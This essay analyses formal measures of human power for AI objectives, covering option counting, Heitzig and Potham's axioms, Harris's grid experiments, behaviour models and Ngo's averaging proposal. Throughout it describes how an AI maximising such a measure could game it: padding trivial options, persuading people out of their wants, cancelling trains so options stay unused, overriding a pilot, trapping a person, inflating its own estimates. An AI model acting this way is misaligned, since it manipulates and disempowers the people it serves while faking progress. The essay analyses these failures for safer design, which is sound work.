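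Which approach is right depends partly on why freedom matters. Sen's *Freedom of Choice* (1987) distinguishes freedom's intrinsic value from its instrumental value as a means to other things. Average optimal value captures only the instrumental value, since an option contributes to it only by being best for some goal. Sen's capability approach asks what people are really able to do and be. A briefing by the development institute ODI (2001) summarises his concern as the capability to achieve what people value, together with what they would choose if they had the choice. The capability approach avoids counting worthless options, but someone must then decide which capabilities are valuable.

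Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take inspiration from Sen but try to avoid making such a list. They point out that the list is hard to compile, and that an AI could use it only with a deep understanding of what human activities mean. Their measure instead covers a wide variety of possible goals, so it has some of the problems of counting.

### When one option becomes several

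Pattanaik and Xu's third axiom leads to the best-known problem with counting. Suppose one traveller's only option is a red train to the coast, and another's is a train to the mountains. By the first axiom, they have equal freedom. If both are then also offered a blue train to the coast, the third axiom implies that their freedom is still equal. A choice between two colours of train to the same place therefore offers as much freedom as a choice between the coast and the mountains.

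An AI that tries to raise the count could do so by adding trivial options. Suppose a traveller can take one line to the coast or one to the mountains, which gives her two options, or 1 bit. If the AI paints the coast trains in eight colours, she has nine options, or 3.17 bits. Opening a line to a third destination instead would give her only 1.58 bits. The AI could also close the mountain line and run coast trains in four colours, which would double her original score to 2 bits while halving the number of places she can go.

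Random payoffs do not solve the problem if the model draws a separate payoff for each colour, because the nine options then score 9/10, compared with 2/3 for the original two. If all the coast trains share one payoff, the score stays at 2/3, because the best of the nine is the better of the two destinations. To group them this way, the designer has to know that colour does not matter to travellers. That is easy to judge for a railway but much harder for jobs or medical treatments, where people will disagree about whether two options are versions of the same thing.

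Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort their measure because some goals come in many more variations than others, and some are much broader. They suggest removing the list and making each possible state of the world a goal. Nobody can then pad the list, but the problem moves into the model of the world, where someone still decides whether a red train and a blue train are different states. Heitzig and Potham had rejected a similar idea in an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They thought single states too specific for complex environments, and expected the resulting goals to behave badly when someone refines the model. That objection still seems right, since adding detail to the model of an unchanged railway would increase travellers' measured power.

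### Where the goals could come from

Independent random payoffs require no data about people and no opinion about what they should want. They worked well enough as auxiliary goals in the small AUP experiments, but there the goals only had to make an AI cautious. A measure of human power also has to rank the ways an AI might help, and most random payoff functions concern things nobody cares about. If every arrangement of the dust in a room is a separate outcome, a cleaner who can rearrange dust in a million ways already has a score very close to 1, so a cure for a disease can hardly raise it.

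Weighting goals by simplicity deals with some of this. A goal that takes L bits to describe gets a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves its weight. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, uses such a weighting in a measure that also tries to separate influence from good service. In the coloured trains example, specifying one of eight colours takes three more bits, so each coloured version of the coast goal gets an eighth of the original weight, and the eight together have exactly the original goal's weight.

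However, simple goals are not necessarily the goals that humans have. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is short, while a full description of what it means for somebody's daughter to recover from an illness is very long. The length also depends on the language used. If switching languages shortens a goal's description by ten bits, that goal's weight rises by a factor of 1,024 relative to a goal whose description stays the same length. A designer can therefore express almost any preference among ordinary goals through the choice of language, and readers may not notice this choice.

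Heitzig and Potham write each goal as a set of desired states, such as all the states in which the traveller is at the coast. They require *coverage*, meaning that every state belongs to at least one goal, so no possible future is worthless to every conceivable person. The result is also easy to interpret because the measure uses roughly the probability of reaching each goal. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate a total by having enormous payoffs.

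Coverage barely narrows down which goals count. A single goal that contained every state would satisfy it, and everyone's power would then be zero bits in every situation. Dividing the states by the colour of the nearest train would satisfy it too. Sets also cannot express degrees of value, so the sea-lover who values the coast at 0.9 and the mountains at 0.4 has to count the mountains as either success or failure.

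Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the goals from what large language models have learned about the things people generally want. This would require no personal data and would bring in some knowledge of which differences matter to people. They argue that it also reduces the risk of getting an individual's goals wrong. But language models have presumably learned most about the goals of people who write a lot, or whom others write about. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate set of goals could lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent testing of the whole approach.

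One could go further and estimate each person's goals from their behaviour. An AI would then protect options relevant to that person, such as violin lessons for someone who plays the violin. Heitzig and Potham object that human goals change, that behaviour does not identify them uniquely, and that predictions of them are unavoidably uncertain. Behaviour also depends on the options people already have. Someone who has never had access to a violin has shown no sign of wanting to play one, so an estimate based on past choices would give that goal little weight, and the AI would have little reason to make it possible. Sen asks what people would choose if they had the choice, which a record of their past choices cannot show.

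The last option is to leave out harmful goals. A measure that includes every goal counts the ability to poison a reservoir as part of a person's power, so an AI trying to raise the measure would have some reason to provide that ability. Most people would probably agree to remove that goal. Removing it has a limited effect, though, because the same means often serve many purposes. A kitchen knife, for example, can be used for cooking or stabbing. If stabbing is left out of the set, making it possible no longer raises the AI's score but doesn't lower it either, so the AI will still hand out knives for cooking. To discourage this, a designer would need to penalize harmful abilities or account for what happens to the victims.

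Heitzig and Potham guard against harmful uses of power by designing the AI to also value the power of other people, including potential victims, and everyone's future power. They expect it to provide dangerous means only if it believes the person will most probably not use them for harm, and to be even more reluctant when the danger is to others. They offer this as a hypothesis without formal analysis, and it depends on the AI predicting people's behaviour well.

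Excluding a goal also removes its protection. If the designers exclude strikes as harmful, an AI could make strikes impossible without lowering the measure. Turner's non-obstruction condition has the same gap because it doesn't cover goals outside the chosen set. A short list of exclusions that nearly everyone accepts seems defensible, but whoever can add to the list can decide which human abilities an AI may take away.

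### How Heitzig and Potham combine goals

To combine a person's chances of reaching the chosen goals, Heitzig and Potham first define C, the person's *attainment capability* for one goal. C is 1 if the present state meets the goal, and 0 if the world has reached a final state that does not meet it. Otherwise C is the average capability in the next state, multiplied by the discount rate γ. For example, if a traveller has a 0.8 chance of reaching the coast in exactly two steps, and no chance otherwise, C is 0.8γ². The average depends on how the person would act if they had that goal, so C is low for a goal that is possible in principle but that the person would never manage to reach.

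The person's individual power, I, is then

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. Someone who can choose between k goals and reach any of them for certain has log₂ k bits. Near-duplicates of goals therefore inflate I in the same way as they inflate a count.

The formula follows from seven axioms. The first four require that

- only the pattern of capabilities matters, not which goal has which,
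- raising any capability raises power, and does so continuously,
- a goal for which two situations offer the same capability does not affect which of them offers more power, and
- adding a goal that the person cannot reach changes nothing.

These requirements imply that power depends on a sum to which each goal contributes separately. The last one also rules out a plain average, which falls when more unreachable goals are added to the list. The requirement that labels do not matter is a substantial assumption, because it counts being able to see one's children and being able to stack stones in a particular order equally if both are on the list.

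Under the fifth axiom, *reliability preference*, moving some capability from a goal that is harder to attain to an easier one increases power. Each extra bit of capability must therefore count for more when the capability is already high. Under the sixth axiom, delaying all goals equally does not change which of two situations is better. A delay multiplies every C by the same factor γ. If each goal contributes C^ζ, the delay multiplies the whole sum by γ^ζ, so comparisons stay the same. Heitzig and Potham prove that only power functions have this property, and the fifth axiom makes the exponent ζ greater than 1.

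The seventh axiom is the reason the measure uses a logarithm. If two parts of a person's life do not affect each other, the person's total power should be the sum of their power in each. A person who can choose any of three breakfasts and either of two routes to work has six combinations, and log₂ 6 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 2.

### Reliability against breadth

The axioms do not determine how large ζ should be, and the choice has moral consequences. Suppose two hospitals each treat the same two equally common diseases, and a person's possible goals are to recover from one or the other. The first hospital always cures the first disease and never the second, so the capabilities are (1, 0). The second hospital cures each disease half the time, so they are (0.5, 0.5). Both average 0.5. With ζ = 2, the squares sum to 1 for the first hospital and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the second, so the first scores higher,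 with 0 bits against −1 bit. (These figures leave out goals that the present state already meets.)

Someone who did not know which disease they would get would have the same chance of recovery at either, but patients who have the second disease would care which one they went to.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) give a more attractive example. They argue that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than a person who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes. The sum for the certain outcomes is 2. For the coin tosses it is 4 × (1/2)^ζ, which equals 2 when ζ = 1 and 1 when ζ = 2. The lower sum at ζ = 2 matches ordinary intuition, because chance decides part of the result when the person chooses a coin toss.

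In the hospital example, though, the person chooses nothing in either case. Reliability preference depends only on the list of capabilities, not on whether a high value comes from the person's control or from an unchosen outcome that happens to suit one goal. It can even favour a change that lowers the average. If capabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 become 1 and 0, their sum falls from 1.2 to 1, but the sum of their squares rises from 0.8 to 1. An AI would then raise measured power by abandoning one goal to make another certain.

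Reliability is still worth valuing because people build plans on things they can count on. A plan that needs the same ability to work twice succeeds with probability C², the value given by ζ = 2. But many goals need an ability to work only once, and a 50% chance of surviving a disease is worth a great deal to someone who would otherwise have none.

Heitzig and Potham justify ζ = 2 mostly by symmetry. If a person can choose any of k outcomes for certain, I is log₂ k. If the k outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, I is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They interpret the first situation as the person having all the power and the second as nature having it all, and suggest that the two scores should be equally far from zero, which happens only when ζ = 2. They add that this value also gives simpler formulas and a close connection to a standard measure of entropy. These are reasons to find the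 formula elegant, but they give little indication of how people would trade a reliable ability for a wider range of less reliable ones. It would therefore make sense to report results for several values of ζ, including values close to 1.

### Weights that follow a person's wants

Heitzig and Potham treat all goals on the list equally, but they describe a compromise for designers who want a more responsive AI. The AI would begin without knowing a person's goals, update its beliefs about them as it observes the person, and weight the possible goals by those beliefs. Designers could adjust how quickly it learns and forgets to place it anywhere between an AI that only empowers people and an assistant that serves their actual goals.

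If the weights follow a person's wants, an AI can raise the score by changing those wants. Suppose a man is equally interested in watching films, for which his capability is 0.9, and in learning the violin, for which it is 0.3. His weighted average score is 0.6. If the AI finds him a good teacher and raises his capability for the violin to 0.6, he scores 0.75. If it instead talks him out of the violin, so that films have a weight of 0.9, he scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, although his capabilities have not changed. To match this by helping, the AI would have to raise his capability for the violin to 0.78. Persuasion may well take less effort than lessons, and it need not involve lies, since the AI could simply recommend films every evening.

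Fixed weights remove this incentive. If each goal's weight stays at 1/2, talking him out of the violin leaves the score at 0.6, while finding the teacher still raises it to 0.75. Making the AI learn more slowly would leave the incentive in place, because any shift in its estimate toward films still raises the score. If the weight on films rises only from 0.5 to 0.54 in the first month, the score rises from 0.6 to 0.624, and it keeps rising for as long as the persuasion works.

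Fixed weights that match a man's interests at 20 will give little protection to whatever he comes to care about at 40. A broad distribution depends less on his past interests, but it gives each goal little weight. With a thousand equally weighted goals, raising his capability for the violin from 0.3 to 1 adds 0.0007 to the average. Raising his capability for two goals he will never have from 0 to 1 adds 0.002, so an AI that maximizes the average and can do only one of these would choose the two goals over the violin.

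A designer might weight goals by what the person would have wanted without the AI's influence. The weights would then change if he discovered music for himself, but not if the AI steered him towards it. This requires the same kind of guess as the baseline for non-obstruction, because someone has to estimate what he would have come to want if the AI had been off. It would also exclude changes he is glad of, such as a love of the violin that began because the AI played him a recording.

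## Modelling what the person can do beside a capable AI

After a designer chooses the goals and their weights, someone still has to estimate how well the person would do at each goal. Turner's average optimal value assumes the person follows the best possible policy for every goal, but people often don't. A capable AI makes this matter more, because it can create options that only a very well-informed person could use.

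Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want to visit any of eight towns. A clerk sells tickets to two of them, so her average chance of reaching her goal is 2/8, or 0.25. An AI then replaces the clerk with a machine that has eight buttons, one for each town. Her power now depends on what the designer assumes about her.

The designer might assume that she plays a *best response*, the policy that serves her goal best given what the AI does. She then presses the right button every time and scores 1. If the designer instead assumes that she keeps the policy she learned before the AI arrived, she walks to the ticket window, finds nobody there, and scores 0. The designer could also use a model of her behaviour that includes mistakes. If the buttons have no labels and she gets one press, she has to guess and has a 1/8 chance of being right. If the AI adds labels, she might press the right button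 nine times in ten.

| Assumption | Clerk | Machine without labels | Machine with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the AI | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy learned without the AI | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour model with mistakes | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.9 |

No policy does better than a best response for any goal, so the first row is an upper limit on what the traveller can achieve, and it will usually be too high for real people. It also leaves out the help an AI can give through labels, which make no difference in that row because the traveller already presses the right button. The same is true of teaching, reminders and plain explanations, so an AI that maximised this version of the measure would have no reason to provide them.

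Measuring power with the old policy usually understates it when an AI creates new options, because people learn to use new machines. It can overstate power when someone has relied on an AI for years, since they may have lost skills that the old policy requires. A behaviour model can err in either direction, depending on how well it fits the person.

Best responses cause a further problem when several players are all making mistakes. If two beginners play chess so badly that a perfect reply to either one's moves would win, a best-response measure assigns both players the power to win, although only one of them can. The same double counting occurs in any game where the players' payoffs always add up to a fixed total. Their measured power adds up to that total plus whatever each could still gain by exploiting the others' mistakes.

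The designer could require each agent's policy to be a best response to all the others' policies, which is called a Nash equilibrium. This removes the double counting, but a game can have several equilibria. If a person and a robot meet in a corridor, they pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. They are also in equilibrium if each picks a side at random, and then they collide half the time. The person's power in that corridor is 1 or 1/2, depending on which equilibrium the designer picks.

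### Training the person first and the AI second

Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, began experiments on POWER with a single agent that moves around a grid one cell at a time. On a three-by-three grid, POWER was highest in the centre. In a maze, a short-sighted agent had about the same POWER at every junction, while a far-sighted agent had the most POWER near the middle. From there it could reach any cell in at most 7 steps, whereas reaching the far corner from a junction near the edge took at least 10. A designer who misjudges how far ahead people plan could therefore protect the wrong positions.

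Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended the work to a person and a powerful AI. (Both are simulated agents.) They avoided the problem of multiple equilibria by training the two in a fixed order:

1. The AI moves at random, and for each possible goal the person learns the best policy in that setting.
2. The researchers freeze the person's policies. For each pair of goals, one for the person and one for the AI, the AI learns its best policy against the frozen one.
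3. They calculate how well the person's frozen policies do beside the trained AI, and average over the pairs of goals.

The random AI in the first step stands for a world in which nobody has built the AI yet. The order reflects an assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that they would seem to stand still. The formula is

POWER_H(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over (R_H, R_A) of [V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)].

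R_H and R_A are the reward functions of the person and the AI. V_H is the value the person gets by keeping the policy for R_H while the AI follows the policy it learned for R_A. Turner's POWER has the optimal value in this place, and everything else is the same. (The short statement of the formula subtracts the AI's reward instead of the person's, which looks like a slip. It makes no difference to the averages in these experiments, because both rewards average 1/2.)

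The AI's POWER has the same form, but its policies are optimal because it learned them against the person it now faces. The comparison is therefore between an AI acting optimally and a person who still acts as if the AI moved at random.

### What happened on the grids

The first experiment put both agents on the three-by-three grid. They could share a cell, so neither could block the other. Each agent had nine possible positions, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Each agent's reward functions gave every joint state a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

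When the person and the AI always had identical goals, their POWER was identical in every state. The person had the most POWER when both were in the centre. With one in the centre and the other in a corner, the person's POWER was slightly higher when the AI had the centre (0.921) than when the person did (0.914). The AI had learned to work around the person's habits, so the person benefited more from the AI's freedom to move than from their own.

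When the goals were independent, the person had the most POWER when they were in the centre and the AI was stuck in a corner. The correlation between the two agents' POWER across the 81 states was about −0.5, so the person tended to have less POWER in states where the AI had more. The AI's own POWER hardly depended on where the person stood.

The researchers also tried mixtures, in which the AI shared the person's reward function with some probability and otherwise had an unrelated one. The correlation rose to zero when that probability was about 0.2. They caution that this figure depends heavily on how the goals are mixed.

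Two agents with unrelated goals, who cannot touch each other, are still at odds here because each joint state has its own reward. The person therefore cares where the AI is as well as where they are themselves. If each agent cared only about its own cell, neither could affect the other on this grid, and the correlation would be zero. So the result applies to people and AIs who want different things from the same situation, and gives much less reason to expect conflict between those who can pursue their goals separately.

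The larger experiment used a maze with 31 cells, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states for two agents. The agents' goals were independent in every test. In half of the tests, the agents could not occupy the same cell, so they could block each other and only 31 × 30 = 930 joint states were possible.

| Environment | Goals | Discount rate γ | Blocking | Correlation of POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
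| 3 × 3 grid | Identical | – | No | 1 |
| 3 × 3 grid | Independent | – | No | −0.5 |
| Maze | Independent | 0.1 | No | −0.54 |
| Maze | Independent | 0.1 | Yes | −0.45 |
| Maze | Independent | 0.99 | No | −0.32 |
| Maze | Independent | 0.99 | Yes | −0.45 |

Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lost POWER when they stood next to each other and so both benefited from keeping apart. One comparison kept the person in the same cell and placed the AI either in the corridor next to them or at a junction further away. Without blocking, the person had more POWER when the AI was in the corridor, where the AI had fewer options (0.680, against 0.653 with the AI at the junction). With blocking, the person had more POWER when the AI was at the junction (0.651 against 0.640).

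For far-sighted agents, blocking made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in one corner, and the AI had its highest POWER when the person was inside the corridor and the AI was close enough to trap them there. The person's POWER in those cells was low. Harris noted in a reply to a reader that the AI would give up options by standing at the mouth of the corridor, so its POWER was higher because it could trap the person, not because it did. This advantage appeared rather abruptly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

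The person in the corridor has the same exits on a map whether the AI is nearby or far away, so counting exits would not show whether the person is trapped.

The correlations show whether the two agents tend to do well in the same states, but not how much power the person has lost. If the AI's training had halved the person's POWER in every state, the correlation would be the same. To judge an AI by its effect on people, we would also want to know the person's POWER in each state before the AI was trained.

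Harris and simonsdsuo concede that their model gives the AI complete information about the person's policy, while the person learns without considering that there might be an AI. When a reader asked whether two agents with the same goal might still fight if neither could see what the other was thinking, they agreed that the model does little to answer the question. The person also never adapts, which Harris and simonsdsuo think is a useful picture of the limiting case, in which the AI learns vastly faster than people, but not of the period before it. They also warn that starting with a random AI can affect the results considerably, and that they tried no other starting point.

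The frozen person is probably most useful as a stress test in a measure meant to protect people. It shows what would happen to someone who went on living as before while an AI changed the world around them. It underestimates what people can do with a helpful AI, because someone who never learns that the AI exists cannot ask it for anything.

### The control panel of the universe

A commenter in an online discussion of human empowerment described the opposite error, in which a best-response measure assigns the highest possible score to someone who has little power in practice. Suppose an AI gives a person a control panel for the universe. For any goal the person might have, some combination of buttons would achieve it. They have all the information they need, but they are not clever enough to operate the panel, and nearly all the buttons they are likely to press make more paperclips.

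The researcher who had started the discussion replied that any model of a rational agent has to allow for limited intelligence, so the case was not too worrying. That seems right, since a behaviour model that includes mistakes would give the panel a low score. But the protection then depends on which mistakes the designer includes.

Heitzig and Potham describe one such model in an appendix to their 2026 paper. Part of the time, with probability ν, the person acts from habit. Otherwise they use soft maximisation, choosing better options with higher probability. If Q(a) is the chance of success that the person expects from action a, the probability of choosing a is

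ν × habit(a) + (1 − ν) × e^{βQ(a)} / Σ_b e^{βQ(b)}.

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. Suppose a traveller can take a train to the coast or the mountains, and β is 2. Without habits, she takes the train she wants with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. If she also boards the coast train out of habit one time in five, she reaches the coast 90% of the time when she wants to go there, but reaches the mountains only 70% of the time when she wants to go there.

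Limited foresight should be modelled separately from discounting. A low discount rate can represent a person who cares little about the future, but many people care about next year and still plan only a week ahead. In Turner's example, a person can have candy now, or wait and then choose chocolate or a hug. Suppose she cares about the long run but compares only the next step. If candy beats waiting, she takes it and gets 2/3 on average. Otherwise she waits and gets the better of chocolate and a hug, which also averages 2/3. Someone who looked further ahead would get the best of the three, which averages 3/4.

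An AI could close this gap by telling her what comes after the wait. It would have a reason to do so only if the measure scored the long run while modelling her as short-sighted. If the designer instead lowered the discount rate, 2/3 would be the best possible score, and the reminder would not raise it.

### Expecting the worst from the AI

The person's expectations about the AI also affect what they can do. Heitzig and Potham (2025) model a person who expects the AI to take whichever permitted action is worst for the person's goal. The AI first works out how this person would behave for each possible goal, then chooses its own policy. Harris's experiments follow the same order, but the person in them prepares for an AI that acts randomly instead of a hostile one.

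In the model, a person decides what to do using their own cautious estimate of their chance of success. The model measures their power, however, by the AI's estimate of how likely they actually are to succeed.

Suppose a resident can try to walk to the coast, which succeeds three times in ten, or press a button that asks an AI to drive her there. The AI would drive her, but it hasn't committed to doing so. She assumes the worst, so she treats the button as useless and walks, and her power for this goal is 0.3. If the AI commits to driving whoever presses the button, she presses it and her power rises to 1. The AI can make this commitment without knowing whether she wants to go to the coast.

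Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for its realism. But the same model also has to predict what people will do. Many would press the button in hope, so the cautious model understates what they can do. Others trust machines too much, and for them the model omits the risk that an AI will disappoint or deceive them. A designer could keep the pessimistic model to reward commitments and check the resulting scores with a second, more realistic one.

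Heitzig and Potham (2026) drop this pessimistic assumption. They take the model of human behaviour as given and let people adapt to what they have seen the AI do, without assuming that they respond perfectly to a policy they cannot see. This is more believable than assuming that people respond optimally or never change their policy, but someone still has to supply the model.

### How many options to offer

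The same paper contains a simple result about how mistakes limit the number of useful options. An AI chooses how many options, k, to offer a person. Each leads for certain to a different outcome, and each outcome is one possible goal. The person expects 1 from the option they want and 0 from the others, so soft maximisation gives them a success chance of

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

Each extra option adds a goal that the person might achieve, but it also makes them more likely to pick the wrong thing. Heitzig and Potham's measure adds up C^ζ over the k goals, where the exponent ζ gives extra weight to reliable abilities. The total is k × C^ζ. Its logarithm changes with k at the rate

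1/k − ζ/(e^β + k − 1).

Setting this to zero gives e^β + k − 1 = ζk, so the best number of options is

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is 6.4, and checking whole numbers shows that six is best.

| Options (k) | Chance of picking the right one | Sum of chances (ζ = 1) | Sum of squared chances (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 3.58 | 2.13 |
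| 20 | 0.28 | 5.60 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 6.95 | 0.48 |

The control panel now gets a low score, as it should. With a million buttons, one for each goal, the person's chance of finding the right one is about 7 in a million, so the panel's score, the sum of squares, is about 0.00005. A single certain outcome scores 1, so an AI using this measure would leave the person with no choice at all rather than give them the panel.

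With ζ = 1, adding options always raises the score, so there is no best number of options. The rate of change is 1/k − 1/(e^β + k − 1), which is positive for every k as long as the person does better than guessing. The sum keeps rising towards e^β, or 7.4, even as the chance of achieving each goal falls towards zero. Modelling people's mistakes is therefore not enough to stop an AI from overwhelming them with options, and the measure also has to reward reliability.

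The case for always stopping at six is less clear. Suppose a person is equally likely to have any of a hundred goals, and the AI chooses how many of them to offer as options. With six options, the person gets what they want 3.6% of the time, since most of their possible goals are missing. With all hundred, they succeed 6.9% of the time. The rule with ζ = 2 therefore nearly halves their average success rate for the sake of reliability. A patient looking for the one drug that works would probably want the full list.

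The result also depends on soft maximisation, in which every extra option draws some choices away from the right one. Suppose instead that a person makes a mistake 12% of the time, however long the menu is. With two options, this person has the same 0.88 chance of success as the one in the table. But the sum of squares is about 0.78k, which rises without limit, so twenty options score 15.5 instead of 1.57. Heitzig and Potham use a fixed error rate in their analysis of when an AI should ask for confirmation. Data on choices between two options could not distinguish the two models, which have opposite implications for long menus.

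Real people also find things in long lists because somebody has put the lists in order. In the model, a traveller with β = 2 who faces 36 tickets picks the right one 17% of the time. If the AI sorts the tickets into six groups of six, so that she chooses a group and then a ticket, her chance rises to 24%, and the sum of squares rises from 1.09 to 2.02 (ignoring the small delay). She still makes mistakes at both stages, but she has fewer wrong options to consider at each. An AI therefore doesn't have to take options away to avoid overwhelming people.

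### What goes wrong if the model is wrong

The best number of options is very sensitive to β. With ζ = 2, it is about 2 for β = 1, 6 for β = 2, 19 for β = 3 and 54 for β = 4. So an AI whose estimate of a person's β is off by one will offer roughly three times as many options as it should, or a third as many.

Suppose the AI assumes β = 2 but the person's true value is 3. It offers six medical treatments, and the person's score is 3.85. Offering all nineteen would have given a score of 5.28. The loss falls mostly on people who wanted one of the thirteen missing treatments. They have no chance of getting it, but would have had a 53% chance if the AI had offered all nineteen. This is paternalism, and the people it harms may never find out, because they don't see what the AI left out. A button that opens the full list would be a simple safeguard.

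Suppose the true value is 1. The person faces six options and picks the right one only 35% of the time, so their score is 0.74, lower than if they had no choice.

An AI that overestimates what people can do can also fail to help them when they need it. Suppose a man has a 40% chance of filling in a benefits form correctly on his own, and the AI's help would make success certain. If the AI believes his chance is already 95%, then with ζ = 2 it expects to gain only 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10 by helping, whereas the true gain is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. It may well spend its time on something else as a result.

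The error may also raise the AI's own score. Raising its estimate of β from 2 to 3 lifts the score of a six-option menu from 2.13 to 3.85, although nothing has changed for the person. Heitzig and Potham's warning about wishful thinking also applies to the behaviour model, and they are particularly concerned about four of its inputs: how often people act from habit, what those habits are, how reliably they choose, and what they expect of one another. It would be safer if somebody else estimated these inputs and the AI could not adjust them in response to its own score.

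A better way for the AI to raise β is to change the person's circumstances. Heitzig and Potham let β vary with the situation, and point out that this gives the AI a reason to prefer situations in which people choose well. For example, it might bring up a difficult decision in the morning instead of late at night. But how well this works depends on how accurate the estimates of β are. If the AI wrongly models anxious people as unable to choose, it will have a reason to keep decisions from them until they calm down.

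### Checking the model against real people

Watching what people choose is not enough to measure their mistakes. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want any of ten towns, and her mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine. She then chooses each town a tenth of the time, whether she always picks the one she wants or picks at random. Heitzig and Potham intend their AI to form no beliefs about a person's actual goals, so it cannot tell a mistake from an unusual wish.

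A test therefore needs cases where the goal is known. Researchers could give volunteers a destination, pay them for reaching it, and vary the number of options. With twenty options, soft maximisation with β = 2 predicts about 28 successes in 100 attempts, while a fixed error rate of 12% predicts 88. Even a small study could distinguish the two models. Researchers should then test the better model on new people and new tasks, because any model with enough parameters can fit the data used to set them.

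Volunteers with an assigned destination may take less care than people choosing their own medical treatment, or more care than people buying a ticket in a hurry. Asking people some time after a real decision whether they got what they wanted would help, although an AI that had talked to them in between could have influenced their answers. The tests should also include the AI, since people behave differently when a machine advises them. Heitzig and Potham do not test a behaviour model on people in either of their papers, and in both they say that experiments with human subjects are badly needed.

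A person's ability to work without the AI should still be measured long after the AI arrives, because skills can fade without practice. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might stop working at any step, so that it avoids policies that leave people too dependent on it. This precaution works only if the behaviour model includes the loss of skills. Suppose an AI does a shopkeeper's accounts perfectly but has a 5% chance of breaking down, and the shopkeeper could once do them correctly nine times in ten. If the model assumes she still can, her chance of having correct accounts is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995. If years without practice have cut her success rate to three in ten, the true chance is 0.965, and only 0.3 when the AI fails. To find out her current success rate, someone would have to turn the AI off for a while and watch her do the accounts.

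## Telling a person's influence from unused options and good service

A designer with a perfect model of what a person can do still has to ask whether the AI will let the person do it. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem when he started the online discussion that produced the control-panel example. He argued that an AI that simply maximised human POWER would never let people use any of it up. Every purchase, for example, leaves them with less money for other goals.

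Suppose an AI controls the trains at a junction with three lines, and its reward each day is the traveller's POWER. While she waits at the junction, her POWER is 3/4. Once she settles in a town, she has one option left and her POWER is 1/2. The AI therefore earns the most reward by cancelling the trains every day. Her POWER stays at 3/4 because it is calculated as if the next train will run.

Something similar happened when Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained a copilot program to help 20 volunteers play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot could not see the flags. Besides a reward for landing, it earned a bonus for the variety of places the craft could still end up, which the researchers estimated from ten random continuations of the flight. This bonus is a rough substitute for channel-capacity empowerment,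 an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can influence later states, whatever its goals. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot had a small bonus, compared with 17% when it had none. When the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

A defender of empowerment replied that the game is too short to be a fair test. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life ahead after landing, a copilot that looked far enough ahead would land. That may be true of the lander, but looking further ahead doesn't help people who want to give up options for good. The traveller who settles by the sea loses the mountains permanently, and an AI that looks further ahead counts that loss for longer.

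### Averaging what people would achieve

Ngo's remedy is to average what the person would actually achieve. For each possible goal, one imagines that the person has that goal, works out how they and the AI would then behave, and records how well the goal turns out. If w(P) is the weight on goal P, and V_P(π) is the result for a person with that goal beside an AI with policy π, then

power = Σ w(P) × V_P(π).

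Turner's non-obstruction condition compares V_P(π) with the AI on and off. The AI that cancels every train now gets a low score, because the traveller stays at the junction whichever town she wants. Ngo expected an AI that maximised this average to balance letting people pursue their goals against preventing them from destroying themselves. The balance would depend on the goal distribution, but he hoped it would not be very sensitive to the details.

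Ngo also saw an advantage in never settling on one goal. An AI that tries to learn what people want may become so sure of its answer that it stops listening to them. Under his definition, the AI chooses its policy for the full range of goals people might have had, so no amount of evidence about the actual goal lets it ignore the others.

The weak point is how to imagine the person having different goals. Ngo gave the example of a world in which humans value paperclips instead of love. Anyone who knows a little about evolution can tell that such a world is bizarre, so an AI in it might realise that the case was hypothetical and behave accordingly. One could instead take the real world and change the person's goals directly, as in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. But then the best policy is something like waiting until the person's goals suddenly and inexplicably change,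 and then working hard for the new ones. An AI with that policy would do little for someone whose goals never changed in this way.

Ngo did not think these doubts were fatal. He said that treating someone as an agent at all means being able to imagine them pursuing some other goal. That seems right for ordinary goals, such as taking a different holiday, but much less so for the strange goals that make up most of a very broad distribution.

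### Three AIs with the same menu

Ngo's average also has a gap that does not depend on strange goals. Take the three outcomes in Turner's game, donuts, dogs and pancakes, with independent payoffs that are uniform between 0 and 1. The person always asks for their favourite. Three AIs each have all three outcomes available:

- The hoarder refuses every request and, at the end of the day, delivers one outcome at random.
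- The mind-reader works out which outcome the person likes best and delivers it, whatever they ask for.
- The servant delivers what the person asks for.

| AI | Score if every option is usable | Value attained | Influence of the person's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarder | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Mind-reader | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Servant | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

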